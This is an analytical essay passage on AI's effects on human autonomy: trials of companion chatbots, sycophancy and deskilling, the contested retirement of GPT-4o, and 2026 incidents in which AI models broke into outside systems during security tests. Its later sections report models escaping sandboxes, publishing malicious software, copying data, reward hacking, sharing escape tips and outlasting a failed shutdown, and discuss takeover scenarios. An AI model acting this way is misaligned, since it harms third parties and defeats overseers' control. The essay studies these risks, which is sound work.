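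Because the study assigned topics at random, the contrast suggests that talking to ChatGPT about personal matters changed whom people wanted to confide in. However, Shi and colleagues give no significance test for the contrast, and they warn that people may not act on their stated preferences. Some of the change may also be ordinary learning. A man who finds ChatGPT better than he expected at discussing his divorce has a reason to use it again, and he has lost no autonomy by noticing this.

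### Companions compared with word games and colder chatbots

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a popular AI companion, or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Replika users wanted company more than the word-game players did on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21.

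With about 78 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.45 SD or more. It is good evidence against a large effect within three weeks, but it could easily have missed one of 0.1 or 0.2 SD. People who saw Replika as more humanlike also said it had affected their relationships with family and friends more, mostly for the better. This is again a correlation, and it relies on people's own judgment of Replika's effects.

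*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial that varied how much the AI acted like a friend to its users. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked with one of five versions of a model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The researchers made the versions warmer or colder by directly adjusting the model's internal activity, so users couldn't undo the change by asking the model to behave differently. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions and described experiences they had never had, while the colder ones were formal and impersonal.

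The warmer versions made people sadder when conversations ended than the colder versions did, by 6 points out of 100. They also increased people's desire for future AI company by 5.8 points and their reliance by 2.7. People counted as more reliant if they acted on what the AI told them or wished they could bring it their problems outside the scheduled chats. The effect on emotional health was 0.00 SD (95% CI −0.05 to 0.05), and the effect on social health was also indistinguishable from zero. On average, a month with a warmer chatbot therefore made people more attached to it without measurably improving or harming their emotional or social health.

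Kirk and colleagues also looked at each person's ratings over the month to see whether a minority fared worse. About 23% became sadder about parting from the AI while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependence is forming. Warmth produced roughly one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when people also discussed emotional subjects. These figures come from trends in a few ratings and are not diagnoses. Still, wanting something more while enjoying it less is closer to what people mean by dependence than heavy use is.

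Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm model, and the warmest version put people off. The median model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than the version that produced the most attachment, so a company that made its assistant a little warmer might unintentionally make users more attached.

Some companies do seem to intend for users to become dependent. De Freitas describes an audit that found five companion apps using emotional pressure when users tried to leave, such as telling them that the companion existed only for them. These tactics kept people chatting for longer. He also cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger. Over a week, each day's conversation brought relief, but the effect didn't build up, so a lonely person would have to keep returning for it.

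### Flattering advice about a quarrel

Sycophancy could affect people's judgement more directly than companionship does. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

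Three experiments with 2,405 people then measured the effects of such approval. In the first two, people imagined being the one at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the readers who had condemned it. In the third, people talked to either a flattering or a franker model about a quarrel from their own lives. The table compares people who got flattery with people who didn't.

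| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, discussed in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest in the live chats, which are closest to ordinary use. Neither the tone of the reply nor the label changed the result, so telling users they are talking to an AI would probably not protect them. The study's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), suggests one reason why flattery works. Flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or to consider that person's point of view.

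People also trusted the flattering models more and were more willing to use them again. Because the trial assigned flattery at random, this result supports the feedback loop that Sharma and colleagues could only infer from users' ratings.

The experiments measured people's intentions just after they read a reply or finished a chat, and some of them may have apologised the next day anyway. No one knows who was at fault in the real quarrels, so some people who became surer of themselves may have been right. In the imagined disputes, the people who weren't flattered were criticised, so the difference between the groups combines the effects of approval and criticism.

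Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared a flattering AI with a neutral one that neither agreed nor disagreed. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering AI didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider the other person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. Much of the harm that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from a lack of helpful criticism. If so, a neutral assistant might fail a user who needs that criticism almost as badly as a flattering one would.

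Ibrahim and colleagues were mainly interested in how AI flattery affects people's other relationships. After one conversation with an AI, 592 people thought about raising the same problem with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had talked to the flattering AI expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (0.18 SD), and more of them felt they had already discussed the problem enough (0.26 SD).

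The researchers then ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, in which those assigned to an AI had 12 conversations with it. People who talked to the flattering AI ended up less satisfied with their social lives than those who talked to the neutral one (5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70), though they spent just as much time with other people. According to the paper's full title, these changes happen "over time", but only the satisfaction result comes from the three-week trial. It is still unknown whether dealing with people comes to feel like more and more effort.

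Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure. The flattering and neutral groups did not differ significantly on three of the trial's four main measures: how well people felt others understood them, how humble they were about their own opinions, and how highly they rated themselves. On the fourth, people who used the flattering AI became almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to their close friends and family.

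Users may not want protection from these effects. When another 500 people tried flattering, neutral and challenging versions, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful.

### Doctors, programmers and students without their AI

Studies of skill can use a more objective test by taking the AI away and measuring how well people do. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths during bowel examinations. The researchers looked only at examinations the doctors did without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three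 months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

A drop of 6 percentage points would mean 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma in every 1,000. But this was not a randomised trial, so the later patients may have been healthier or the doctors busier. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 10.5 points, and 19 doctors are too few to show how large the drop would be elsewhere. Doctors who had each done more than 2,000 examinations are also unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have become less attentive because they were used to waiting for the AI to flag adenomas, and that might be quick to reverse.

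In a randomised trial reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them, and let half use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster at the tasks.

Programmers who asked the assistant to explain ideas did much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code, although this may be because they were more curious to begin with. The trial was small and lasted about an hour. It shows people failing to gain a skill, whereas the Polish doctors may have lost one they already had. Both could have the same effect on a profession after a generation, as today's learners replace retiring experts.

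In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 as an aid to maths practice with nearly 1,000 Turkish students. Students who used an ordinary chat version scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, but 17% lower in a later exam where no one could use it. Students who used a version that gave hints instead of answers scored 127% higher in practice and did about as well in the exam as those without AI. The loss of skill therefore depends heavily on how the assistant helps, and developers could probably prevent it if they wanted to.

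### Which lost skills reduce autonomy

The driver in Sharma and colleagues' example can't navigate by the stars, but she still chooses where to go, and if the GPS sends her to the wrong town, she finds out from the first road sign. Losing judgement is different because people use it to choose their goals and to decide when to trust an adviser. Someone whose judgement has weakened may follow bad advice about her marriage for years without any comparably clear sign that it is wrong.

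A lost skill is therefore most dangerous to autonomy if the person needed it to decide what she wants or to notice when the AI is wrong. By this standard, the Polish result is mainly a problem for patients, because a doctor who misses more adenomas can still live by her own values. But it also bears on whether people could take work back from AI, since the staff of a hospital that switched off its system would be worse at the job than they used to be.

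Programming is a harder case. The quiz tested both knowledge of Trio and the ability to find errors in code. Not knowing Trio matters little, because a programmer can look it up, but she has to be able to find errors to check what an AI has written. If many engineers lose that ability, an AI system could more easily slip something harmful past them. That would make a sudden loss of control more likely, even though each engineer might feel as free as before.

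Cheng and colleagues came closest to studying judgement, since seeing a quarrel from the other side is part of judging it well. But they measured a verdict on one quarrel, and a person can judge one quarrel badly without having lost any ability to judge. None of these trials ran a direct test, which would have people take their personal decisions to an assistant for six months and then give them new dilemmas without it. Such a test could also include some slanted advice to see whether they noticed.

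### Whether the effects last, grow and spread

If slow erosion is happening, the effects of using AI should persist after people stop, increase with exposure and carry over into decisions they make without it. Researchers have hardly tested whether the effects persist. Four weeks after the Replika trial ended, Guingrich and Graziano asked people whether they had kept up their daily task, and according to De Freitas, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. This is mildly reassuring, though the participants hadn't sought out a companion themselves.

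People who choose their own AI companion may be harder to discourage from using it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people chat with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of these, 108 had stopped using it, and the rest had mostly kept their habits. Those who had used it most intensively at the start were later more likely to treat it as a companion and confide in it.

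Heavy chatbot use at the start had no direct link with well-being a year later. People who were still heavy users then reported slightly lower well-being, mostly because they also spent less time with others in person. Use that was one standard deviation (SD) more intensive went with 0.17 SD less time with people, and each SD of time with people went with about 0.14 SD more well-being, so the difference in well-being was only about 0.02 SD (0.17 × 0.14). Because the same survey measured use, time with people and well-being, it can't show whether the chatbot replaced time with friends or made up for time already lost.

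The evidence on whether these effects grow over time is better, but mixed. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed emotional subjects relied on the AI more than people who discussed politics, and the difference grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Sadness at parting also rose faster with the warmer versions, mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. People also found the warmer versions more engaging, but that gap shrank from 11 points to 4. In the three-week sycophancy trial, the shift towards asking AI for advice appeared early and stayed about the same size. A month is too short to show whether the effects that grew would level off too.

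Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, looked for effects beyond people's conversations with a chatbot. In this Google DeepMind study, 992 people talked with an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They felt closer to it each day and became more willing to take its advice. In two of the three groups, people also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice.

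The third group, whose AI had read a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire, stayed as comfortable asking friends and experts as before. The researchers suggest that this AI seemed more like a machine and so less like a substitute for a person. As in the ChatGPT trial, every group talked to an AI, so the other two groups' drop in comfort might have come from spending five days thinking about strained relationships.

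Of the studies here, only those of doctors, programmers and students tested how well people performed without AI. All three found some loss, at least when the AI did the work for them. The tasks were finding adenomas, coding and maths, where someone else can mark the answers. Nobody has yet run an equivalent test on people who have spent months asking an assistant about personal decisions, such as whether to leave a job or forgive a friend.

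## The withdrawal of GPT-4o and the users who fought it

In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, taking the assistant away from people who had confided in it for months. No researcher has done the same. The episode shows how users and OpenAI behaved when the company tried to withdraw a model that many people loved, but without a control group, we can't tell from it what the model had done to its users' judgement.

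### From the flattering update to retirement

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for the next 451 days. The flattering update appeared on 25 April 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI withdrew the update and explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, but that would not necessarily prevent attachment, since someone attached to a model may be satisfied with it for years.

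OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August. Most users lost access to GPT-4o that day. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes the protest that followed under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, but only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

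The dispute continued while the model was available. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, reports that in September OpenAI confirmed it was switching some sensitive or emotional conversations to other models, regardless of which model the user had chosen. In November a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who posts as "roon", called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and publicly hoped it would die soon.

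On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) said that subscribers had needed more time to move their work to newer models and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said that newer models now offered more of that warmth and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ordinary accounts on 13 February. Business and education customers could use it inside custom chatbots until 3 April, and developers could still use an older version after that.

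### OpenAI's estimates of attachment and distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published between GPT-4o's restoration and its retirement, estimates the share of weekly ChatGPT users who showed signs of attachment or serious distress. It gives no user count, but Tech.eu reported in the same month, October 2025, that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. The last column shows how much less often an updated GPT-5 gave undesirable replies than GPT-4o did in difficult conversations, as judged by clinicians.

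| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Fewer undesirable replies from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% |

Some people showed more than one of these signs, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. The total is between 1.2 million and about 3 million people a week.

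The estimate could also be far off because signs of attachment are so rare. Suppose 0.05% of users are truly attached, and OpenAI's software catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.14% of users, close to the published figure, but about seven in ten of those people would not be attached. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but did not say whether it had corrected its estimates for them.

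Many people are unwell before they open ChatGPT, so the figures don't show that it caused anyone's distress. The comparison between models is more relevant here, because OpenAI was still offering subscribers a model that, in OpenAI's own tests, handled people in distress worse than its replacement did. The clinicians were advising OpenAI and agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, but the difference between the models appeared in all three areas.

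### What the protesters asked for

Lai's study covers 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work. Some people had named their version of it. One, who called theirs Rui, wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui", so moving their chat history to another model would not have brought Rui back.

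Many were also angry about losing the choice. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. They were hardly more likely to express grief. This suggests that users resented how OpenAI removed the model as well as the loss itself, though the study counted words and can't show why users wrote them.

Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the way it wrote and responded, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. The percentages are approximate, because GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, sorted the posts and Wu has checked only some of the results. Still, both studies suggest that grief was not the only reason for the protest. A designer who has spent a year learning how to get good drawings out of one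 model, for example, has a practical reason to want it back.

### The lawsuits

Other users and their families say that ChatGPT did serious harm. Plaintiffs in California allege that it reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, describes the lawsuits in its *Case Update* as arising from GPT-4o.

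In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would spare the company the stricter rules of product liability. The families say OpenAI put emotional intimacy ahead of safety and that this was a design defect.

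A separate federal suit alleges that ChatGPT played a role when a man killed his mother and then himself. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that a judge refused in April to halt the suit. The rulings in all these cases have so far been procedural, and none decides whether ChatGPT caused a death.

State governments have also sued OpenAI, with Florida filing in June 2026 and eight more states on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and they cite its models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company set out to make users dependent. They also raise concerns about AI agents committing computer crimes that their users did not intend, so their complaints touch on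 both slow erosion and sudden loss of control.

If the states are right, OpenAI meant for users to become attached. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, in the New York Times, reports that OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before the month-long trial it ran with MIT. This is some evidence against the states' view, since a company can't easily aim for an effect it has not measured. But it can reward whatever keeps people coming back, and attachment may follow even if no one at the company asked for it.

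The litigation and the alleged harm continued after OpenAI retired GPT-4o. The Lebanese family's suit concerns a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, and the most serious conversations it describes took place in late March and April. GPT-4o was no longer available in ordinary accounts by then, so another model was probably involved.

### Whether attachment made the model harder to switch off

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, brought it back a few days later, and removed it again 190 days after the first removal. This delay makes the case relevant to both pathways. People grew attached to the model through ordinary use, which is how slow erosion would work, and their attachment then helped delay its removal. Had GPT-4o been hiding a dangerous goal, it would have had six more months to pursue it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers this a safety problem in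 itself, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

OpenAI never lost control of GPT-4o, however. It chose to remove the model, restore it, move individual conversations to other models and finally retire it. Only its willingness to act was in question. In April 2025 it had reversed the flattering update within days, though hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT. Few of them could have become attached to a version that new, so the contrast with August, when OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users objected, is consistent with the idea that attachment slows a withdrawal. It is equally consistent with OpenAI having a stronger reason to act in April. The April update had an obvious fault, whereas OpenAI presented the August change as an upgrade and had little reason to insist on it once customers objected.

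OpenAI may have restored GPT-4o more to protect its revenue than out of concern for grieving users. It gave the model back only to people who paid, although free users had lost it too. But users' attachment mattered to revenue too, because attached customers are the most likely to cancel. If, for example, 100,000 subscribers paying $20 a month had left, OpenAI would have lost $24 million a year. A company would surely give up that much to prevent a disaster, but perhaps not to retire a model only somewhat worse than its replacement.

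The protesters were also few. Wu found posts from 6,270 accounts, or about one for every 130,000 weekly users. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but that figure understates its following because only paying users could choose it. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. A small group of paying users who care a great deal can evidently delay a company's decision.

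Protest delayed GPT-4o's retirement but did not prevent it. Posting peaked around February 2026, when OpenAI retired the model anyway. If protest alone had determined the outcome, users should have done better in February than in August. But by February the company had warmer models to offer and fewer customers to lose. Those models may have shifted users' attachment instead of reducing it, so the next withdrawal could be just as hard.

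Some of the protesters' other demands would have weakened OpenAI's control much more than the delay did. In about a fifth of the posts that made a demand, users opposed changes to the model's behaviour, including OpenAI's rerouting of sensitive conversations for safety. In another 976 posts, users asked OpenAI to preserve the model long term or allow its independent use, for example by releasing its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. OpenAI did not release the weights. If it had, no one could have switched off every copy once people had downloaded them.

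The episode is good evidence that users' attachment to a model can delay a withdrawal that nobody considers urgent, but weak evidence that it would protect a model in an emergency. The difficult cases are those in which a company has reason to suspect that a model is misaligned but cannot prove it. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a committee in this position votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. When a vote is that close, angry customers might change the outcome. A misaligned model could also encourage its users to defend it, much as some companion apps already send pleading messages to people who try to leave.

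Lai recommends easing such endings with archives of past conversations or continued access to old models. Many protesters also wanted fair notice. These measures would probably reduce distress and resistance, but a company facing a dangerous model could not wait two weeks to withdraw it. The company would need to tell users in advance that it might withdraw any model without notice, and to have a replacement ready for those who depend on the old one.

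### The users' own defence

Many of the protesters would reject the idea that their attachment was a weakness to manage. "The Human-AI connection is not a bug," one wrote. Another credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression. In thousands of posts, users objected to being portrayed as addicted or deluded. They had chosen to confide in a model, thought it did them good and wanted to continue. On coherentist accounts of autonomy, people govern their own lives when their motives fit their considered attitudes, and most of these users met that standard. The company threatened their autonomy because it could remove part of their lives overnight.

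This defence deserves weight, particularly when it comes from people who had few others to talk to. But users' approval is weaker evidence when a model flatters them, since trials have found that flattery makes people trust a model more. People whom GPT-4o harmed are also unlikely to have campaigned for its return. And a bond that a user freely chose can still become hard to leave, which she may not discover until she tries.

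OpenAI could have learned more by withdrawing GPT-4o from a randomly chosen group of subscribers two months before the rest, then comparing how the two groups were sleeping, working and getting on with other people. If the first group had soon recovered, or had started seeing more of their friends, the users' defence of GPT-4o would look weaker. If they had still been struggling after two months, that would probably have meant either that GPT-4o had given them something its replacements could not, or that they had come to depend on it too heavily to recover quickly.

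## AI models that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026

OpenAI could switch GPT-4o off whenever it chose, even if it hesitated to. A different problem came to light in the summer of 2026, when AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google were found to have got into other organisations' computer systems during security tests, without their developers intending it. These cases are the most direct evidence so far on whether AI systems can get past the limits people set, as they would have to in any sudden loss of control.

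### Four break-ins by Claude models

Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures how well the model can hack. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. In four such exercises, all built by the testing company Irregular, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The instructions did not limit where Claude could search, and the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released products.

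Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined the incidents, which involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | What it did outside the test | How it interpreted what it found | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly described everything as a simulation | The session timed out while it was preparing another package |
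| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Mistook a real company for its fictional target, copied user data and, in at least one run, deleted an account | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it lost access to the company's system |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target had shut down | Ran checks and wrongly concluded that it was on a copy of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
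| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's personal information | Treated the machine as part of the exercise | It reached the limit on how much text it could process |

The damage was limited. Anthropic thinks all 15 machines that installed the package belonged to security companies checking new software for threats, and the registry that hosted the package removed it within an hour.

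Nobody at Anthropic noticed the break-ins while they were happening. The company started looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar case on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says it stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July and identified three of the incidents the next day. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either. The fourth incident took place in January but came to light only in August. The break-ins went unnoticed for weeks or months, even though a sudden loss of control might seem easier to notice than slow erosion.

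Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe as these seven runs. Only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed even possible signs of internet access, which a model needs to break into systems online. The search is good evidence that such incidents were rare at Anthropic, but it provides little evidence about how often a model would do this if it had the chance.

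### Why Anthropic changed its verdict

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. Its models had expected a simulation, so they had some reason to treat real systems as part of it. By September, the company had concluded that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. It blamed two kinds of misalignment as well as the misconfiguration. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

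The case for biased reasoning comes mainly from experiments on Mythos 5. The researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, only 1% of Mythos 5's actions included a clear statement that evidence came from real systems.

They also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious package, this time with stronger evidence that its target was real. The model said the target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in roughly 45% of replays with or without the stronger evidence. Telling the model outright that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

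Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the exercise came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. This looks more like a tendency to continue what it was already doing than a settled plan to defy people. That tendency could still be dangerous, because an agent that works alone for 30 hours takes thousands of actions after reading its instructions.

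Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, so more evidence of this made no difference. Prohibiting access reduced its engagement with the real company's site from 69% of unmodified replays to 23% when the prohibition was a notice on the site, and to zero when it came from the model's operator.

The internal research model had seemed the most encouraging case because it stopped by itself, but when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the run, the model would have had about a 49% chance of stopping within 120 actions (1 − 0.945^12). If its decisions were closely linked, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

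Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning, but it now regrets one decision about Mythos 5's training. It had made two versions of the model, only one of which had practised accepting failure when a task was impossible. Employees found the other version much more usable, and the two had scored about the same on Anthropic's alignment tests, so the company released the more usable one. It now thinks this choice probably made Mythos 5 more misaligned. OpenAI also released its flattering GPT-4o update partly because the people who tried it liked it. Choosing models that people enjoy using can therefore contribute to either pathway.

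### OpenAI's agents and cases at other companies

OpenAI's incident came closer to an escape than the one involving the Claude models, which had used a connection that people left open by mistake. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company's agents got around controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of its own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face.

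OpenAI's agents also worked together. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they set up a message board where they exchanged tips on their tasks and on escaping the test environment. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the hardest 22%. They seem to have cooperated mainly when they were stuck, which suggests that their behavior was aimed more at solving the tasks than at escaping.

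Fortune describes this behavior as an extended form of reward hacking, in which a model learns in training to earn rewards through shortcuts its developers didn't intend. OpenAI may have accidentally encouraged it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents in one training run increasingly exploited their surroundings when their proper tools didn't work, and were sometimes rewarded for it.

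Anthropic's replication supports this explanation. The company built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and tested eight of its ordinary models in it, none of which attacked. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack attacked in 38% of runs. The researchers made the break-in easy, so the experiment tested willingness to attack rather than skill.

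CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) that Meta had confirmed a similar incident. The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's model had breached three companies. OpenAI disclosed further cases in which its models had gone beyond their intended limits during tests by outside evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute.

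The institute also reported a case involving Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it then took a series of unauthorised actions. An accidental connection therefore can't explain the incident. Anthropic's finding that its models hid nothing covers only the four incidents in its own tests, not this one.

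### OpenAI's pause in September

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tightened its test environments and network access. In the company's next incident, on 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

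This time the company's monitoring caught the breach, but its automatic shutdown failed. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the alert came within 15 minutes and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's changes. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also reviews each model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

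The 35 seconds begin with the order to stop, so the full delay also depends on how quickly people or software detect a problem. If detection again took 15 minutes, a model would have nearly 16 minutes to act instead of almost three hours. That would be a large improvement, but an AI system can still do a great deal in that time.

OpenAI regained control, so the incident does not count as a sudden loss of control, but it still shows why an off switch should be tested before an emergency. A company needs monitoring and shutdown to work at the same time. Nobody noticed the problem in Anthropic's cases, and in OpenAI's the monitoring detected it but the shutdown failed.

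### Tests of newer Claude models

Anthropic built new tests based on the incidents. One gave models a hacking exercise they could solve only by going outside its limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because another AI was trying to provoke the behaviour.

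Another test used ordinary programming and data tasks that didn't ask the models to hack anything. The models could complete the tasks only by probing or breaking the limits of a sandbox, a closed environment in which a model works. Mythos 5 tried to cross those limits in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Some models therefore tried to cross limits outside hacking exercises too, but it seems possible to make this much less common.

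The main reason for caution about these results is that models often suspect they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, which the company released in November. In 43% of the transcripts, researchers' readings of the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a choice it made. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

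The rates in Anthropic's tests could be too low or too high. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual in order to pass, while one that thinks nothing is real may behave worse than it would outside a test. In the break-ins, models behaved recklessly while describing their surroundings as simulated. In Anthropic's hacking replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they also called their surroundings simulated. The drop from Mythos 5 to the newer models is more informative than any single rate.

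Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents were disclosed. Anthropic kept the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### How close the incidents came to a takeover

A takeover needs capable AI systems that pursue aims people didn't intend, seek power, hide what they are doing and become impossible to stop. The incidents are clear evidence that AI systems can act capably beyond the limits set for them. They also weaken the objection that AI is too unreliable for long plans. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions, and when one approach failed it tried others for hours, but it was still trying to finish the exercise when its time ran out.

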